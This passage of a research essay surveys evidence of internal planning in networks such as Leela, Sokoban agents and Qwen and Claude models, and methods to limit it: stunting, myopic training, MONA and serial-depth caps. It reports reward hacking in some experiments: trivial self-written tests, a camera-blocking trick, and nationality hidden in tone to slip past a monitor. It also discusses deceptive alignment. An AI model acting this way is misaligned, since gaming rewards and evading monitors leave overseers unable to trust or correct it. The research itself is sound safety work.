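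Their first experiment used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see what changes. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. Leela keeps separate internal values for each square, so they could copy one square's values from the altered board into the puzzle run. When they did this for the square where the third move would land, the probability Leela gave the correct first move fell sharply. In one of the later layers, the average effect was enough to cut a probability of 50% to about 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, the average effect would cut it only to about 37%.

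They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. This connection depends on one number out of about 1.5 million similar ones. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

Finally, they used a probe, a small classifier trained to extract a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. It identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

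The 92% figure applies only to these selected puzzles, so it doesn't estimate how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. If it doesn't, Leela would still look ahead but would not clearly be a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to more distant moves and to comparison between lines. Probes found information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, though with low accuracy at that distance. To test for comparison, Cruz assembled 609 puzzles in which Leela was roughly undecided between two lines. Disrupting the values for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. Cruz cautions that these methods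 can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela does not always follow its own lookahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct solution but the final output was wrong. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The lookahead mechanisms found in 2024 were working normally in these positions, but the late layers shifted toward quieter, safer moves, apparently because sacrifices are usually bad. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

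This result makes planning harder to measure from behaviour, because a network can plan more than its moves show. A small change to its late layers can make it use that planning.

### Sokoban

Leela learned from a program that searches, which may explain why it looks ahead. That explanation doesn't apply to the evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no search algorithm or explicit model of how the game works. Krueger, a co-author, had called complete prevention "mad hard" in 2020.

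Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the agent they studied would store its plans square by square, for instance by marking the direction in which it would later push a box off a square. Probes could read these directions from the agent's internal values, and together they formed routes from boxes to targets.

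The routes developed in ways that resemble a search. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. The agent sometimes abandoned a short route that was blocked and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate. The agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the point in training when it started forming internal plans.

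To check that the plans affected the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered its internal values to mark the short route as unused and the long route as its plan. In levels where the agent itself had two possible routes, it followed the longer one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Alterations of the same size in random directions succeeded about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

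In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the algorithm in a similar Sokoban network. Certain groups of internal values store the direction a box will move from each location. The connections between these groups encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a learned model of the game. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. This is a form of backtracking, a standard technique in search programs.

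These networks are recurrent, meaning they carry stored values from one step to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that such memory would favour mesa-optimization. But it isn't essential, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent. These results don't refute Vendrov's argument, since Sokoban is close to the randomized mazes he listed as an exception. They do show that trial-and-error training can produce an internal planner without anyone building one in. It is still unknown whether it will do so in most environments.

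### Language models

The experiments on language models use tasks that closely resemble two examples from the 2020 discussion. One is rhyming, as in Maxwell's poem. The other is choosing between "a" and "an", which, as a commenter pointed out, requires some idea of the next word.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. The researchers tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had therefore chosen the last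 word in advance and had an alternative available, but the experiment doesn't show that it compared complete versions of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen (April 2026) apply a stricter test, which requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the words before that one so that it fits. A model completing "Someone who studies the stars is" would plan backward if an internal representation of "astronomer" made it write "an".

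Hanna and Ameisen analysed five models from Qwen-3, a family of openly available language models. A model can do fairly well by always choosing "a", which is much more common than "an", so the informative measure is how often it produces "an" when "an" is correct. Only the largest of the five, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Removing its planning features made it worse at the task. On rhyming couplets, though, they found little backward planning. A model might represent a rhyme in advance but do little to make the preceding words lead up to it.

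These findings support Maxwell's claim that next-token training can produce planning, but most of the planning is modest. To choose "an", a model has to represent one word it hasn't written yet, but it doesn't have to follow several possible futures and compare them. Maxwell himself classed the "a" and "an" example as a learned heuristic. However, planning became more reliable in the largest model. Shah had guessed in 2019 that a network that used search would stop needing it if it were made larger and trained the same way. The Qwen-3 results are some evidence against that guess, although they concern a simpler kind of planning than tree search. The models in both studies are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so these results can't set an upper limit on how far current models plan.

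### What complete prevention would cost

A developer who wanted to prevent all internal optimization would have to decide what to do about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. For instance, a model given several English words and their translations into an invented language may work out the pattern and translate the next word.

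In simple cases, this can amount to running an optimizer within a forward pass. Suppose that the prompt contains pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3, and the model has to supply the missing partner. One method is to assume that y = wx, start with w = 0, and take a step of gradient descent to reduce the squared error. With a loss of half the summed squared errors, a step of size η gives:

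*w = η(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10η*

If η is 0.2, then w is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. For any set of examples, the prediction for a new input x is η times the sum of yᵢxᵢx. A transformer, the standard network for language models, can calculate a sum like this with its attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens according to how well they match the current one.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, trained small transformers on simple sequences and found that they made predictions by building an objective from the earlier part of the sequence and then reducing the error on it. Calling this mesa-optimization, a term from 2019, is defensible, but these networks only fit a rule to their examples and do not choose actions for their effects on the world. Jenner and colleagues note that such algorithms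 are quite distinct from lookahead. They also point out that most studies of them use simple tasks and networks built for research, so large language models may learn in context by a different method.

If in-context learning counts as mesa-optimization, a complete ban would remove one of the most useful abilities of language models, with little obvious benefit to safety. Exempting it would require a definition that separates fitting a pattern from planning an action. The two may be hard to distinguish inside a network that does both, particularly when fitting the pattern means predicting what a person with a plan will do.

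### Replacing learned search

Engineers could build search into the system instead of forbidding it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest including an explicit search algorithm and training the network only to provide the objective or evaluate each option. Since the system can already search, training should be less likely to produce another search inside the network. Engineers would also know where the search is and could set its depth. This approach doesn't guarantee alignment, because the learned objective might still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

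Leela's policy network learned to look ahead even though the full engine has an explicit tree search, so adding explicit search may not prevent a network from planning internally. The network probably learned this because of its training target. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, the network learns to match how often the tree search visited each possible move, and looking ahead is a good way to predict the results of that search. Training a network only to score positions might encourage this less, but knowing what will happen next is useful for scoring positions too.

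Making models less expressive is a more certain way to prevent mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a tabular model, which learns a separate output for every possible input, can never be a mesa-optimizer, because it only looks up answers. But it also can't generalize. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need an entry for each of about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token passages. Engineers can build models between a table and a modern network, but the properties that allow search, such as size and flexibility, are largely the ones that make modern networks useful.

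Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture, speculatively, that the smallest or shallowest circuit able to solve a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Even if this is true, current training would not benefit from it because, as Vendrov points out, gradient descent keeps a network's size and running time fixed and does not look for the smallest circuit. Penalties on computing time move training toward such circuits but do not reach them. A later section considers what these penalties achieve.

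### Checking that no planning remains

A developer who tried one of these methods could not confirm from the network's behaviour alone that the method had worked completely. Leela's discarded solutions show that a network can look ahead without acting on the result, so the developer would have to examine the network's internals.

The methods that found planning in Leela and the Sokoban agent depended on good guesses about where to look. Both networks have internal values that correspond to squares on a board, and the researchers guessed that future moves would be stored in the values for the squares involved. A negotiation or a software project has no board to guide such a guess. If a probe found nothing, the network might not be planning, or it might be storing its plans in a form that the probe can't read. Cruz acknowledges that even in chess these methods may miss effects that are spread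 over many components.

Rare planning would be hard to rule out even with a perfect detector. If a network planned on one input in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random inputs would have about a 90% chance of missing it. A developer would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of catching it, and more if the inputs that trigger planning appear only after deployment. A proof based on the network's structure would avoid this sampling problem, but such proofs are easy only for systems that cannot search, such as lookup tables.

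## What does limiting a model's lookahead achieve?

A developer who can't rule out all internal planning could still try to keep it from looking far enough ahead for most plans to gain control. Engineers can't directly set how far ahead a learned search looks, but they can change what training rewards, as all the proposals for limiting lookahead do in some way. Maxwell suggested two in 2020, and other researchers have since tested related methods.

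### Beam search

Maxwell based his argument on beam search, a common algorithm for generating text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities that a language model gives to its words. The simplest way to generate text is to pick the most probable word every time, but this can lead to a dead end, like "orange" in the cheese poem. Beam search keeps several partial passages instead. At each step it extends them all, calculates the probability of each result, and discards all but the most probable few. The number it keeps is called the beam width.

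Suppose the beam width is 2 and the model again gives "orange" a probability of 75% and "marigold" 25%. To keep the example short, we treat the whole next line as one step. The best line after "orange" has a probability of only 2%, because almost nothing rhymes with it, while the two best lines after "marigold" have 10% and 8%.

| Partial poem | Probability |
|---|---|
| "marigold" and its best next line | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 |
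| "marigold" and its second-best next line | 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.020 |
| "orange" and its best next line | 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015 |

Beam search keeps the two poems with "marigold" and drops "orange", although "orange" was the likelier word at first.

Maxwell then imagined an amplified copy of the model. The copy runs a beam search, finds which words the surviving passages begin with, and averages the result with the model's original probabilities. With equal weights, the probability of "marigold" becomes (25% + 100%)/2 = 62.5%. If the real poem has "marigold", gradient descent will move the original model toward the copy. Maxwell thought a transformer could learn something like this internally, since beam search needs fewer sequential calculations than other optimization algorithms. The number of layers would still limit how far ahead the transformer could look.

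Beam search may not represent useful lookahead well in ordinary prose. Others in the discussion reported that it works well for short tasks with a fairly definite answer, such as translation, but makes open-ended text repetitive. Maxwell accepted that searching for probable passages would tend to miss the surprises in human writing.

### Training on masked words

Maxwell first proposed changing the task. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In the cheese poem, such a network would see the next line and could choose a word that rhymes with it, without imagining continuations. Maxwell expected this to reduce the incentive for lookahead but not remove it. For example, a network that had to fill in a strong player's hidden chess move would still benefit from working out what the move leads to.

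It was unclear how well a model trained this way could write. Maxwell hoped it could write by revising. A model that designs an aircraft from beginning to end can fit the wings to the engine but can't go back and fit the engine to the wings, whereas one that edits its draft can do both. He also suggested keeping a population of drafts, using the model to mutate and recombine them, and selecting the most plausible. A commenter who worked on language models guessed that a model would generate better text the more often its training hid everything after a given point. But that is next-word prediction, so training that improves a model's writing may also reward lookahead.

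Selecting among drafts is a form of search, and Maxwell conceded that the system as a whole could still produce harmful plans. He preferred a search outside the network anyway, partly because engineers can change its strength without retraining.

### Stunting

His second fix keeps next-word prediction but blocks the updates that would reward lookahead. He called this stunting, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and went through five versions of it.

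**Version 1** compares the model with its amplified copy before every update. Training skips the update if the copy gave the actual next word a higher probability than the model did. In the example, training would skip the poem if the next word were "marigold" but use it if the word were "orange". Maxwell noted that skipping updates would slow training down. It would also distort what the model learns. If poets write "marigold" 84% of the time in such places, the model trains only on the other 16% and becomes even more confident in "orange".

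**Version 2** adds a penalty that pushes the model away from whatever the copy predicts. Unlike skipping updates, this might also weaken lookahead the network has already learned. Maxwell saw a risk that the network would learn to work out the copy's prediction so as to avoid it, which requires the lookahead the penalty is meant to prevent.

**Version 3** tracks how far updates move the model toward the copy and how far they move it away, then rescales them so that the two amounts balance. Training then rewards neither lookahead nor its opposite, and it wastes fewer updates than version 1. The model would keep giving "marigold" a probability of about 25%, however often poets used it.

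**Version 4** deals with words that beam search overlooks. In the example, "marigold" fills both places in the beam, so the search ignores a third candidate such as "saffron", even if it has good rhymes. A network could benefit from looking ahead for such words without the comparison detecting it. Maxwell therefore proposed sampling from all possible continuations, as if the beam were infinitely wide, though he wasn't sure how to do this in practice.

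**Version 5** covers kinds of lookahead that don't resemble beam search. Developers would train a second system, a "lookahead amplifier", to improve the model's predictions with any kind of lookahead it can find. They would then balance the model's updates against the amplifier's, retraining the amplifier as the model changed. They would also hold back a different kind of lookahead for testing. If adding it still improved the model's predictions, the model was probably not already doing it. The finished product would include the amplifier to restore the accuracy lost to stunting.

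All five versions compare predictions without examining the network's internals. Stunting would therefore also suppress a learned heuristic against words with few rhymes, so the model would lose harmless knowledge along with lookahead. Stunting could also miss optimization that isn't much like lookahead. In Maxwell's example, a network processing a text about a newly discovered animal might use some internal optimization to work out what the animal is like, in order to predict how the writer will describe it.

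No one seems to have published a test of any version. The commenter who worked on language models was doubtful. When he tried to push a model away from its most likely word, the probability mostly spread over bad options instead of moving to the second-best one. He also expected a model stunted to prevent beam search to learn some other kind of lookahead. Maxwell suggested a test using the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers could choose maps on which always going to the nearest city gives a poor route, train a network to list the cities of the best route in order, and see whether stunting keeps it from learning to search.

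### Preparing for later tokens

A transformer can also prepare for the future by storing information. When it processes the tenth token of a text, its attention mechanism reads internal values it computed at the first nine. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two possible explanations for why those stored values often contain information about later text. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something that is useless for the current prediction and stores it for later. The other is breadcrumbs, in which whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones, so the current prediction doesn't get worse.

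Next-token training does reward pre-caching, even though it scores each prediction separately. Training adds up the errors at all positions and calculates how each weight affects the total. The weights as used at position *i* affect the error at that position, and through attention they also affect the errors at later positions. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position *i* and ℓⱼ for the error at position *j*, the gradient is:

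*sum over all i, and all j ≥ i, of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ*

These terms form a grid with a row for each *i* and a column for each *j*. The diagonal terms, where *j* = *i*, reward the network for the current prediction. The off-diagonal terms, where *j* is greater than *i*, reward it for making later predictions easier. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

Wu and colleagues remove the off-diagonal terms and call the result myopic descent. The network can still read its earlier internal values, but training no longer rewards it for making those values useful later. They call a network myopic if no change to its weights would improve its current predictions overall while the earlier values stay fixed. The myopia gap is the lowest error a myopic network can reach minus the lowest error any network of the same design can reach. A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough,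 and a large one means pre-caching matters. Wu and colleagues also prove that myopic descent produces a myopic network, but the proof assumes an error surface with a single valley, which real networks don't have.

To check that networks can learn to pre-cache, researchers built a task that practically requires it. At each position *n*, the network receives a random number *xₙ* and the result of a biased coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the network only has to return *xₙ*. If it lands heads, the network has to return the sum of sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this by calculating sin(10*x*) for each number when it arrives, storing the result, and adding up ten stored values when the coin lands heads. Otherwise it has to calculate ten sines at once in a single layer, which is much harder.

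| Chance of heads | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A network that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sums. Probes confirmed that the ordinary networks were storing sines. In the first row, each sine has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, but ordinary training still taught the network to calculate and store it.

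On real text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-weight versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. The last column below converts cross-entropy into the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.

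| Version of GPT-2 | Cross-entropy | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
| No use of past states | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Reading past states improves the ordinary model's score by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, so about 94% of the benefit remains without any reward for preparing. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the current token, and fell behind as the text got longer. Another model, trained to predict only the current token while reading past states from the finished ordinary model, scored 3.26, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

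Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight models from the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the gap between ordinary and myopic models widened steadily from the 70-million model upward. They take this to mean that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones can't. However, they started from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so part of the gap may come from the myopic versions having to unlearn any pre-caching. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation. Today's leading models are far larger than 2.8 billion weights, so myopic training could hurt their performance more than it hurt GPT-2's.

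Myopic training greatly reduces accuracy at arithmetic, even in a small model. A network of GPT-2's size multiplied four-digit numbers by eight-digit ones correctly 99% of the time after ordinary training and 26% of the time after myopic training. Padding the numbers with zeros helped the ordinary network, apparently because it used the extra positions for hidden calculation. The same padding reduced the myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute is for predicting the next token, but they did not test this.

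Myopic descent would not stop the lookahead that Maxwell described. A network that computes possible rhymes in advance to choose between "orange" and "marigold" improves its *current* prediction, and the diagonal terms reward that. Myopic descent removes the reward for storing information for later positions, while stunting targets lookahead within a single prediction. A developer who wanted to discourage both would need both methods.

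### From tokens to actions

Looking ahead to predict a poem is fairly harmless. It is more worrying in agents that take actions, especially those trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things out, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high total. A reward that arrives many steps later can therefore make an early action more likely. This is how agents learn long plans, including plans for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

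Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents to look only one step ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and most of the team, including its senior author Rohin Shah, worked at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected future reward. Under MONA, it learns to choose the action that maximizes:

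*immediate reward + the overseer's approval*

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made before seeing any consequences. The overseer may be a person, a model or a written rule. The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is a good idea. What happens at later steps doesn't affect the training signal for the current one.

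The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on about 1,100 short programming problems. In the first step, Gemini wrote ten test cases for a problem. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. In the second step, Gemini wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

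One of the problems is to determine whether a triangle has two equal sides. Suppose the model writes ten varied tests and an honest 300-character program that passes eight of them. The test-writing score counts for a tenth as much as the program's, so after a length penalty of 0.6 the total is 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.3. If every test instead uses a triangle with two equal sides, the tests are still correct, and a 50-character program that always answers "true" passes them all. Its length penalty is only 0.1, so the total is 0.1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.0. These scores are invented, but under ordinary training the model did learn to write tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained models had lower measured rewards but wrote better programs. Each method had ten training runs, and both used the same rewards.

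In the triangle example, MONA gives varied tests and easy tests the same score of 0.1 at the first step. This removes the incentive to write easy tests but adds no incentive to avoid them. The MONA-trained models kept writing good tests because the original model already tended to, so a model without that tendency might not have done as well.

The other main experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes toward a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then score twice. If scoring once takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25, the honest plan earns 0.90 and the trick earns 1.75. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the original team's published data for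 agents controlled by neural networks:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Scores once, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent was trained to maximize reward. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led to the trick. When they added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task and those with long horizons cheated, but some horizon in between worked. This is encouraging for partial suppression because the limit doesn't have to be as tight as possible. But the researchers could find the safe range because they knew what cheating looked like. With an unfamiliar trick, a developer would see only that the reward rose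 as the horizon got longer.

### The performance cost

A MONA agent will nearly always earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained agent, because it doesn't maximize total reward. This helps when the reward is flawed, as in the programming task, but hurts when the reward is correct. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move beforehand, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

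The method can exceed human ability, however. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from there, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can pick an action the expert would have missed. If the approval reflects perfect play, the agent plays perfectly. How much performance the agent loses therefore depends mainly on how well the overseer can judge a step.

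In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did great harm. They expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, once developers could no longer do this. Until then, a developer who adopted it would accept lower scores than competitors in return for protection against strategies that nobody had observed.

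### From short lookahead to long

A limit on lookahead might not last if a small change can turn a network that looks two steps ahead into one that looks twenty. Maxwell raised this possibility in reply to nostalgebraist's argument that looking far ahead is of little use in predicting text. Maxwell suggested that short lookahead might be useful in ordinary text, and that the network could then develop long lookahead by chance, which could be useful for something else, such as chess moves.

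He guessed that this would apply to recurrent networks but not to transformers like GPT-3, and nostalgebraist agreed about transformers. A recurrent network runs the same computation repeatedly, so if one pass extends a plan by a step, ten passes might extend it by ten. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. If one layer learns to extend a plan, the next layer has to learn to do so separately, and the plan can't get longer after the last layer.

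The experiments on planning fit this guess, though none of them tested it. Extra computing time improved the recurrent Sokoban agent's plans, while Leela's transformer showed only faint traces of the seventh move. A limit that held while a recurrent network was being trained might therefore fail if the network ran for longer. A transformer's layers set a firmer limit within one forward pass, but a language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can extend a plan over many passes, limited only by how much it can write.

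### Does myopic training produce a myopic model?

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Models trained only to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs, and an agent trained one step at a time can likewise act coherently over many steps.

A model can learn to plan far ahead from its training data. In another online discussion of GPT-3, a commenter proposed an experiment to detect a model that trades present accuracy for future accuracy. Researchers would insert long runs of a made-up word at random places in the training text. Each run is very easy to predict once it starts, so a model that made this trade would predict the made-up word more often than it appears, because starting a run would make the text that follows easier to predict. The commenter didn't expect GPT-3 to do this, because nothing in its training lets future rewards affect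 present outputs. Someone replied that the data could still push the model to plan ahead, since the people who wrote the text were planning ahead. A clearer case would be a model trained to predict the moves of a chess program that searches, which is roughly how Leela's network learned to look ahead.

An agent can also carry out a long reward hack by accident. The first step may look good in the short term, and once the agent has taken it, the rest may be within its horizon. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a horizon of a given length rules out longer hacks. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher reward, using a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than deliberate ones, since harmful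 long-term strategies that look good are hard to find without searching for them. That seems reasonable for an agent that really doesn't search.

MONA offers less reassurance about mesa-optimizers. Developers would normally apply it to a model that has already gone through other training, as in the experiments with Gemini. If that earlier training had made the model deceptively aligned, the model could choose whichever actions the overseer approved of, and training with MONA would not push it to change. MONA makes further training less likely to create a long-term mesa-objective, since long-term plans no longer get extra reward, but it doesn't remove one that already exists.

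The length of a step also matters, because MONA does not limit planning within a step. In the programming experiment, one step was a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens, and training rewarded the response as a unit. At the second step, for example, the model could have written a program that listed the expected answers to its tests, and MONA would have rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps short enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within one. They acknowledge that nobody knows how short that is for a highly capable agent.

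### Long plans that return through the overseer

Under MONA, the long view comes from the overseer, so long-term reward hacking can come back the same way. This depends on how much the approval is based on what actually happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | How a long reward hack could still pay off |
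|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Only if the overseer would plan it too |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Its first step has to look useful to the overseer |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a high reward and doesn't mention that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
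| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | The hack works in the simulation |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Any hack pays off, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers tested a version of the fourth method on invented loan applications. At the first step, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. At the second step, the model saw only the rewritten text and decided whether to approve the loan. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor almost never penalized this. With MONA, changing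 the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

The researchers then replaced the first-step approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision. The agent being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because this led the frozen copy to the rewarded answer. The agent still looked only one step ahead, so the change in approval must have brought the hack back.

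MONA rules out some of the easiest ways to produce approval. Several automatic methods score the steps of a task by running it to the end and checking the result, which is information MONA has to exclude. Careful human judgment of every step would be safer but expensive. A compromise is to train a model to imitate the overseer, but the agent may then find actions that this model wrongly approves of.

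Heath, an independent researcher, tried learned approval in the grid with the camera. He trained simple classifiers to estimate how likely each action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating, then used the difference as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Training for as long as in the original experiment would show whether the agent cheats once it is capable enough to do so.

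## What does limiting hidden computation achieve?

Stunting and MONA change what training rewards, so neither stops a network from using a planning ability it picked up some other way. Developers could instead limit how much computation a network has for planning. This would constrain any search inside the network, however that search developed.

The most important limit is on the number of steps a network can take in sequence. A chess network can't predict the reply to a move until it has worked out the position after that move, and it can't choose its next move until it has predicted the reply. It can examine many candidate moves at once, but it has to look ahead one move at a time. In a transformer, the number of layers caps these sequential steps. If working out one move takes three layers, a 15-layer network can look at most five moves ahead in a forward pass, even with wider layers.

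Some problems can be solved in fewer sequential steps than the obvious method takes. Suppose a network has a table of the next stop from every town on a bus route and must work out where a passenger will be after eight stops. Following the route takes eight lookups in a row. But the network could combine the table with itself to get every two-stop journey, combine the result with itself to get every four-stop journey, and do this once more to get every eight-stop journey. That takes only three steps, though it also means working out journeys from towns the passenger never visits.

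Chess has far too many positions for this trick. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a more general result about Markov decision processes, the simplified environments used in the power-seeking theorems. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size can solve the planning problem for these environments in a small number of serial steps. They take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. The result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't rule out short or approximate plans.

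### A smaller target for training

Maxwell argued for starving a mesa-optimizer of computation to make training less likely to find a competent planner. He thought that two competent planners with slightly different goals would be close together in the space of possible networks, so training that aims for one with human values could easily find one whose values are not quite right, especially if competence develops first. Even running such a network during training might be dangerous. He thought that competent and incompetent planners were further apart, and that starving the network of computation would make a competent planner a smaller target.

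These distances were Maxwell's intuitions, and the argument has a drawback that he didn't discuss. Suppose 100 training runs in 1,000 would produce a competent planner, and 20 of those planners would have the wrong goal. A cap that leaves only 10 competent planners might cut the dangerous ones from 20 to 2, but it would also cut the useful ones from 80 to 8. Developers who still want a system that plans would need another source of planning, which for language models can be written reasoning.

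### Measuring serial depth

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. To count operations consistently, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network into steps that take at most two numbers as input. Adding eight numbers then has a depth of 3, because the network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of only 10, so very wide calculations can still be shallow.

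A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It extends serial depth because the model reads each token it has written and starts again from the bottom layer. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque* serial depth as the longest chain of operations between points that people can read, such as written tokens.

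They calculated upper bounds on opaque depth for Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models. The bound is 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the larger model has 27 times as many weights but a bound only 2.6 times as high. If the smaller model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its longest chain can reach about 4.5 million operations, but its opaque depth is still at most 4,490.

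Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* internal values per token and a text of *S* tokens:

*depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)*

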